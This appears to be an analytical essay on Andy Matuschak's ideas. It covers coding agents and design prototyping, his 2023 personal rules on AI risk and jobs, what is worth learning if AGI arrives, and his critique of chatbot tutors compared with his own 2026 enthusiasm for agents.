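Matuschak argues that teams don't fix this. A designer has to persuade a programmer that an idea is worth building, but a really new idea seldom becomes persuasive until its inventor has used a working version and improved it. Matuschak has often been the programmer in this situation. He could refuse, which blocked his colleague, or put aside his own work for an idea whose appeal he didn't see. His saddest example is Ted Nelson, who spent fifty years on a version of the web in which every piece of writing would connect to everything else. Nelson couldn't build it, so he wrote books about it. When he later got parts of it working, they were less compelling than he had promised.

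Matuschak's evidence that coding agents are changing this comes from 2025, which he spent working with two designers who could program a little, but slowly. At the start of the year, agents could build small design ideas, but the results broke after a couple of revisions. By the end, the designers were regularly making prototypes and improving them over several weeks. For much of the year, the group had avoided building an unusual system for laying out interactive content because the project looked big and frightening. Then one of the designers built it overnight with agents. That same week, the other turned pencil sketches of a moving 3D visualisation into a prototype that ran on the group's real data. A few times, the designers built something they had tried to explain to Matuschak months earlier, and he finally understood it.

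This report is vivid, but it comes from a collaborator, covers two people he calls talented, and has no comparison group. Both already had design training and some programming experience, so their experience is weak evidence about the domain experts he also hopes to free. The prototypes show that designers can now build more of their ideas, but not that the ideas are better. Matuschak would reply that ideas can't get better until somebody builds them. He points out that Bas Ording worked out the iPhone's scrolling in rough prototypes whose code Apple never shipped. That example supports the value of prototypes, but it also shows that a designer could sometimes make them without agents.

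Matuschak himself has raised a deeper difficulty with the diagnosis on Bluesky. Video games also need both programming and imaginative design, yet interface invention seems more common there. One answer is that game companies can profit from new interface ideas, as he allowed in his argument about public goods. If that is the reason, money matters more than he suggests in the talk. There he dismisses the market as an explanation because amateurs and academics, who don't depend on sales, also produce underwhelming interfaces. But academics have their own incentives, which he has elsewhere blamed for discouraging ambitious work.

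Matuschak attributes his modest success as an inventor mostly to being both a designer and a programmer, which is rare, and he hopes this advantage will disappear within a few years. He considers himself less imaginative than the designers he most admires. Decades of programming have taught him to look for general rules, which helps when an idea is ready to become a system but puts too much pressure on it early on. He suggests that university programmes in human-computer interaction should perhaps look more like art schools with technical electives.

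### Attention and Pico

In the same year, working with coding agents all day left Matuschak's attention "fragmented, unfocused, impulsive". He would wait for one agent, switch to another task and have to rebuild his train of thought each time. He and his collaborators all caught themselves sending instructions back and forth to avoid thinking carefully about a problem.

Nio Ono, one of the two designers, described the experience to Matuschak in two ways. Ono feels "unleashed" and free to act, but also lives in "an eternal present", can hardly recount the last few months and feels "bereft of outcomes or memories" despite all the activity. Matuschak presents the second description as the downside of the first. The second also complicates his evidence, because Ono was one of the people whose productivity had impressed him, yet wasn't sure what had come of it.

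Matuschak had already listed "programmable attention" among his main interests in *§What's top of mind*, which he last updated in July 2023. He uses the term for systems that deliberately direct what someone thinks about and when. Quantum Country's review emails are a simple example. A more recent letter to patrons is titled "Working with blips: our second system" and subtitled "A year of augmented attention work". "Our" may refer to the same two designers, whose project he never names in the talk.

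By May 2026, Matuschak had written on his homepage that he had been on "para-academic leave" since late 2025, "helping make Pico, a conservatory for human attention". He doesn't explain there whether Pico is a company, a product or a place, or how long he expects to stay, though "leave" suggests that he means to return. An earlier version of the page describes him as an independent researcher supported by his patrons. The current page still gives his focus as an augmented book that helps people understand, remember and use what they read, but that sentence was already in the earlier version, so it probably describes the work he has left for now.

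## His views on AI: risk, personal duty and learning

Three years before he praised coding agents at MIT, Matuschak was unsure whether he should build anything with AI. OpenAI's language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, shocked him. He thought it could beat a well-educated teenager at many, perhaps most, short mental tasks, and it gave him more and more ideas for new interfaces. He had read about the dangers of AI for years but treated them as somebody else's problem, like nuclear non-proliferation. Now his own work might add to them. In *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, a working note from that spring, he wrote that ruling out designing with these models might more or less mean giving up his career.

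### Wanting AGI, but more slowly

Matuschak is usually enthusiastic about new technology, including genome editing, brain-computer interfaces and cryonics. He also wants AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual work a person can), but he would like it "done more slowly", or perhaps more carefully. In 2023 he was concerned that AI models were improving much faster than anyone's ability to deal with the harm they might do.

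He thought society could absorb some of that harm, including the harm from training on copyrighted work, biased answers, students who cheat and people who form unhealthy relationships with AI. He didn't think these were harmless, or that society would cope automatically. He expected artists to suffer, for instance, but saw this as part of a larger economic upheaval.

That upheaval is the first fear he names in *Ethics of AI-based invention* (2023), an essay he wrote for patrons in April and made public in May. He also feared cyberattacks, targeted misinformation, AI weapons, and people using AI to seize and keep power. He expected more baffling accidents as people handed decisions to systems they don't understand. He worried about superintelligent AI with the wrong goals too, but thought there was plenty to be concerned about without it.

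His emphasis on misuse partly explains his reaction to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic wrote that AI might matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, and that it wasn't confident this would go well. Matuschak called the statement "awfully unpersuasive" in *Anthropic*, a note he last updated in April 2023. He complained that it didn't discuss incentives, although the company's founders, funders and employees would all have enormous reasons to speed up. If Anthropic meant to resist that pressure, he wanted to know how. He also found no explanation of why other laboratories would pay attention to its safety research, and almost nothing on "bad people doing bad things", which then worried him more than technical failures of alignment.

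These are objections to a document, and Matuschak doesn't show that Anthropic had given in to the incentives he describes. He also admits he may not know the right people there. But a company that asks for trust while building the technology it warns about needs to explain why it will keep to its good intentions under competition.

### What one designer owes

*Ethics of AI-based invention* covers a much narrower question. Matuschak wanted to make an experimental reading interface that used a language model, and he asked whether he should. He doesn't accept any single moral system, so he borrows what he finds useful from several.

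People in San Francisco mostly found his worry puzzling. One told him, a little sheepishly, "you're just not that important", because AI was already moving so fast that nobody would notice any acceleration he caused. Matuschak thinks this is basically right about his direct effect, but he also worries about the people who imitate him. Young designers look up to him, and his work had already changed what some of them chose to do. Startups copy him too, and he depends on this because he leaves it to others to turn his research into products. But he can't expect a startup to copy his ethics, and successful copies attract venture capital, which he calls "an almost pure force of acceleration".

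This is a good reply because it starts from influence he already knew he had. The effect of his restraint is harder to judge, because investors had plenty of AI ideas to fund in 2023, and a startup that couldn't copy Matuschak's reading software could easily have copied someone else's.

He set himself several rules as a result. He would not publish or deploy an AI system unless he thought it likely to bring significant social benefit, and he would not share unfinished AI work until he was confident of that. When he did publish, he would do so with "zero hype", writing about the harms, saying little about what the models could do and focusing on the design. He would not gush about other people's AI projects on social media, and would be even more reluctant to appear as a featured guest at AI events. This was a real sacrifice for him, because he develops his ideas by talking about them in public.

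His rule on jobs was harder to work out. He began by asking what would happen if every inventor felt free to build any AI tool that seemed useful and low-risk. Each tool might be harmless, but together they could put people out of work at an unprecedented rate. But a ban on inventions that displace jobs would be far too broad, because it would have ruled out the steam engine. How much people suffer depends on how quickly a technology spreads, whether it makes society richer, what help the unemployed get and whether they can do the new jobs. Typesetters could use some of their knowledge in digital graphic design, but Matuschak doubts that customer service staff could move as easily into the jobs AI support systems create.

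He tried to write a rule that covered all this but decided that applying it would require clairvoyance. So he chose a simpler rule. He would not work on any AI application likely to cause meaningful direct job losses until safety nets looked much stronger or something else eased his concern.

He accepts that this rules out self-driving cars, though he dislikes the conclusion because so many people die in road accidents. He didn't want to displace 2–3% of the American workforce while other AI systems were also putting people out of work. He proposed instead to tax the new vehicles, and perhaps the insurers who would save on medical bills, and spend the money on pensions and programmes for displaced drivers. People often told him that the printing press had caused wars too, and that everyone is glad to have it. He answers that Gutenberg couldn't have foreseen those wars, whereas the makers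 of self-driving cars can foresee some of the harm and could reduce it.

The case for compensating drivers seems strong whatever happens to employment, but the case for staying out of the industry depends much more on forecasts. Road deaths are certain and happening now, while the harm to drivers depends on driverless vehicles spreading quickly, drivers struggling to find other work and governments doing little about it. If one engineer's absence barely delays self-driving cars, it also protects very few drivers. Matuschak's rule makes more sense as a decision about what he is willing to take part in than as a way to save jobs.

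Other traditions gave him commitments that depend less on prediction. The Christian instruction to love one's neighbour gave him the idea of collecting individual people's stories about AI, because talk of policy makes it easy to treat people as abstractions. Buddhist ideas about craving helped him notice when a project attracted him mainly because he wanted approval. Drawing on the philosopher John Dewey, he promised to let the public take part in the decision to deploy his first AI system, and to withdraw it if people decided against it. He didn't yet know how this would work. He also saw that Dewey's method of learning from experience is a poor one when a single mistake could do tremendous damage.

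Matuschak did not feel obliged to switch to AI safety research, partly because he thinks safety work and work on making AI more capable are hard to separate. His example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model partly on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers invented the technique to make models follow human preferences, but it also made them much more capable. He decided the reading interface was acceptable for now, "with numerous caveats".

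### What would still be worth learning

In *What's worth learning if we have AGI?*, Matuschak (2024) looks for tasks that people could never fully hand over to AI, however good the models become. This matters for software that helps people learn, which might seem pointless if AI could do most intellectual work.

He had asked GPT-4 to translate a complicated program from JavaScript to Python. The translation had serious bugs because the two languages handle numbers differently, and he needed to know both languages to find them. He thought this was temporary, because the model had all the information it needed and a better one would get it right. By early 2026, he was using complex plugins whose code he hadn't supervised.

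A composer who wants to write a cello concerto, by contrast, doesn't yet know what the piece should be, and finds out by trying themes and reacting to them. An AI can supply themes, but if it takes over the whole process, the result won't be the concerto the composer would have written. Matuschak thinks much of architecture, business and software design works like this. People in these fields will still need what he calls taste: a stock of ideas and techniques, a sense of what effect each would have on the work, and the ability to see whether it had that effect.

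Taste also requires some technical knowledge. A cook who understands braising can apply it to anything, but one who has only followed recipes may not think to braise the fennel on a cold evening. Someone inventing Bitcoin with an AI's help would have to understand what was wrong with earlier digital currencies to know what to ask for. Matuschak is less sure that taste requires details such as a programming language's syntax, which he already hardly needs. He also points out that people develop judgement by solving problems, so if an AI solves all of them from start to finish, it is unclear how anyone would learn to steer it.

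He acknowledges that his boundary is uncertain. A doctor making a diagnosis uses taste in Matuschak's sense, but the patient either has the disease or doesn't, so an AI could in principle do the same job. Even for the concerto, the argument shows only that the composer has to choose, which doesn't mean that choosing well takes years of training. The argument is strongest for activities that people value doing themselves, since someone who enjoys playing the cello gains little from a machine that plays it perfectly.

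Matuschak has since returned to the question in *What kinds of learning will be valuable in a world with powerful AI?*, a note he updated in November 2025. He writes that the best model scored 92% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. People with PhDs scored 65% in their own fields.

### Sam's project

Two months after the AGI essay, Matuschak described how he would like AI to help people learn. His talk *How Might We Learn?*, where he also presented Quantum Country's results, starts from a disagreement among educators. One side wants people to learn by taking part in something real. The other points out that beginners need explanation and practice, because they can take in only so much at once and soon forget it. Matuschak thinks both are right and that the usual compromise, the project-based course, often achieves neither aim. He once took one on computer graphics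 because he wanted to make 3D games, but ended up working on a project he didn't care about, using mathematics he didn't understand.

He illustrates his alternative with mock-ups about an imaginary learner called Sam, a software engineer who is bored at work and fascinated by brain-computer interfaces. Sam tries to read the research papers, but too much in them is unfamiliar. An AI that knows Sam's university courses and past work suggests a way to start. The researchers behind one paper never published the software they used to process brain signals, so Sam could build an open version.

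The AI has access to the paper, the data and Sam's code, so it can use all three to explain a puzzling line. When Sam has to reduce the number of samples in a signal, the AI makes an interactive figure from Sam's own data that shows peaks disappearing as the sampling rate falls.

When Sam gets to band-pass filters, which keep some frequencies and remove others, short answers in a chat are no longer enough. The AI recommends a thousand-page textbook and marks several routes through it. The shortest is 25 pages and explains what the filters do and why. Longer ones cover the mathematics and how to build a filter. Notes in the margin connect each section to Sam's project. Matuschak prefers this to having AI write a new book for every reader, because people in a field need texts they can all refer to.

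Afterwards, Sam's phone shows short questions based on what Sam highlighted and asked. Their wording changes each time and they get harder, which is meant to prevent the parroting that Matuschak noticed in his own practice. Longer exercises appear inside Sam's actual code. The AI also suggests a local meeting of people who work on brain technology, where Sam gets to know a scientist.

Matuschak draws four design principles from the story:

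- Bring guidance into the real activity, so that Sam gets help while working.
- When separate study is necessary, connect it to the learner's own purpose.
- Help people find a manageable way into a field and meet others who work in it.
- Make study effective, with practice that varies and deepens over time.

Sam's story is a persuasive way to explain these principles, but it isn't evidence that they work. It also assumes that the AI can read everything that has ever appeared on Sam's screen. Matuschak deals with the privacy problem by supposing that Sam consents and that the AI runs on Sam's own computer. Sam is also a skilled adult who already knows what they find exciting.

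### The trouble with tutors

Most people who discuss AI and education imagine a chatbot that tutors students. Matuschak agrees that chatbots are very good at answering unusual questions and getting people unstuck on routine tasks. But he thinks their designers underestimate human tutors, and he makes four comparisons.

If Matuschak hired someone to teach him signal processing, he would explain that he wanted to work on brain-computer interfaces and would expect every lesson to serve that aim. A chatbot tutor instead has a list of things the student should know. A human tutor could sit beside him, watch him work and take over the keyboard for a minute, but the chatbot is in "a windowless box" and sees only what he passes under the door. The human would also get to know him over many sessions, while the chatbot forgets him. A good tutor also shows how a serious person in the field thinks and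 what they care about. Matuschak supposes that this, more than having mistakes corrected, was the real benefit of having Aristotle as a tutor.

His moral concern about AI in education follows from the first comparison. He fears that designers will treat children as defective because they don't know what they are supposed to know, and will use AI to find and fill the gaps. He admits this is a caricature. He would rather have software that prompts learners to say where they want to go.

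He develops the point in *Exorcising us of the Primer* (2024). The Primer is an interactive book in Neal Stephenson's novel *The Diamond Age* that helps a poor girl, Nell, rise to power. Many people who make educational technology dream of building it, as Matuschak once did. He still admires how it lets Nell learn by doing, responds to her curiosity, takes her feelings into account and never leaves her stuck for good. When she fails to light a fire, for example, a gust of wind blows dry leaves towards her.

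But the Primer has secret goals for Nell and manipulates her to reach them. Its sponsor wants independent thinkers, yet Nell spends her childhood on problems the book chooses, in a fantasy world cut off from other people. Matuschak doesn't believe that someone raised this way would suddenly start posing interesting problems of their own.

He also rejects two lessons that technologists take from the book. One is that games could teach everything. Games like *Portal* teach players complex ideas, but their designers threw away dozens of mechanics to find one that was fun, and nobody can count on finding a fun one for every topic. The other is that people can learn everything by discovery. Someone straining to solve a problem may have no attention left to learn from it, and even Nell has to read ordinary books.

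His own argument has a selection problem too. He bases his ideal on the times when he and other people learned the most, usually while absorbed in a project they loved. These are successes, mostly of capable adults, and he says openly that he is designing for himself. A school also has to teach children to read and do arithmetic before they can know what projects these skills would allow.

### The case for AI tutors

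Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, made that case in a 2023 TED talk, *How AI could save (not destroy) education*. One-to-one tutoring works very well but is too expensive for most families, and Khan argued that AI could give every student a tutor. He demonstrated Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, which asks students for their next step instead of giving them the answer. When a student asked why they should learn something, it asked what they cared about and tried to connect the lesson to that. This partly answers Matuschak's complaint about purpose, though Khanmigo still starts with the lesson and adds a reason to care about it afterward. That objection may matter little to a student who would otherwise have no tutor.

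A controlled trial also supports the builders. Gregory Kestin, Kelly Miller and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, studied 194 Harvard physics students. Each student learned one topic in a well-taught interactive class and another at home with an AI tutor, and chance decided which group used the tutor first. Students typically learned more than twice as much with the tutor, in less time. The instructors had designed it carefully and given it worked solutions, so the result may not apply to an ordinary chatbot. Students took the tests right after the lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much they would remember or be able to use months later. The trial is good evidence that an AI tutor can teach a set lesson well, but it didn't examine Matuschak's main objection, which is to having somebody else set the lesson.

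Assistants have also changed since 2024. Some now remember earlier conversations, and coding agents can read and edit a person's files and run the results, so the windowless box no longer fairly describes the best tools. Sam would benefit more than most, because the project is mostly code. But an agent might write the signal-processing software itself, and Sam would have a working program without understanding filters. Matuschak's other two complaints are harder to address with better engineering. An assistant that remembers a student's mistakes is still not a mentor in a field the student hopes to join.

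### The 2023 rules and the 2026 talk

In *How Might We Learn?*, Matuschak repeated that he was "tremendously worried" about AI's effects, adding biological weapons to his list of concerns, and that he wouldn't feel comfortable doing research on more powerful models. He sounded very different at MIT two years later. He estimated that coding agents let him build perhaps ten times as fast, described his collaborators' year with them as "truly wild" and called the agents "great news for invention".

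This doesn't clearly break his rule about jobs, which covers AI systems he works on himself. At MIT he was using other companies' agents to build tools for reading and writing. He had also promised only that he wouldn't promote AI uncritically, and he spoke at length about how the agents had affected his attention. Much of the talk is about software design, as he had said it should be.

The promise of "zero hype" is harder to reconcile with his MIT talk. In 2023 Matuschak had worried about drawing young designers towards AI, but at MIT he told an audience of interface researchers how much it had done for two designers. He also passed quickly over jobs, mentioning the claim that computer science students are "screwed" as one side of a noisy debate about agents. He dismissed the whole debate with "Whatever" because he was more interested in imagination. He doesn't mention the 2023 rules in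 the talk or explain how his view of them has changed. When he wrote them, he called them tentative and said he was sure his views would "evolve rapidly".
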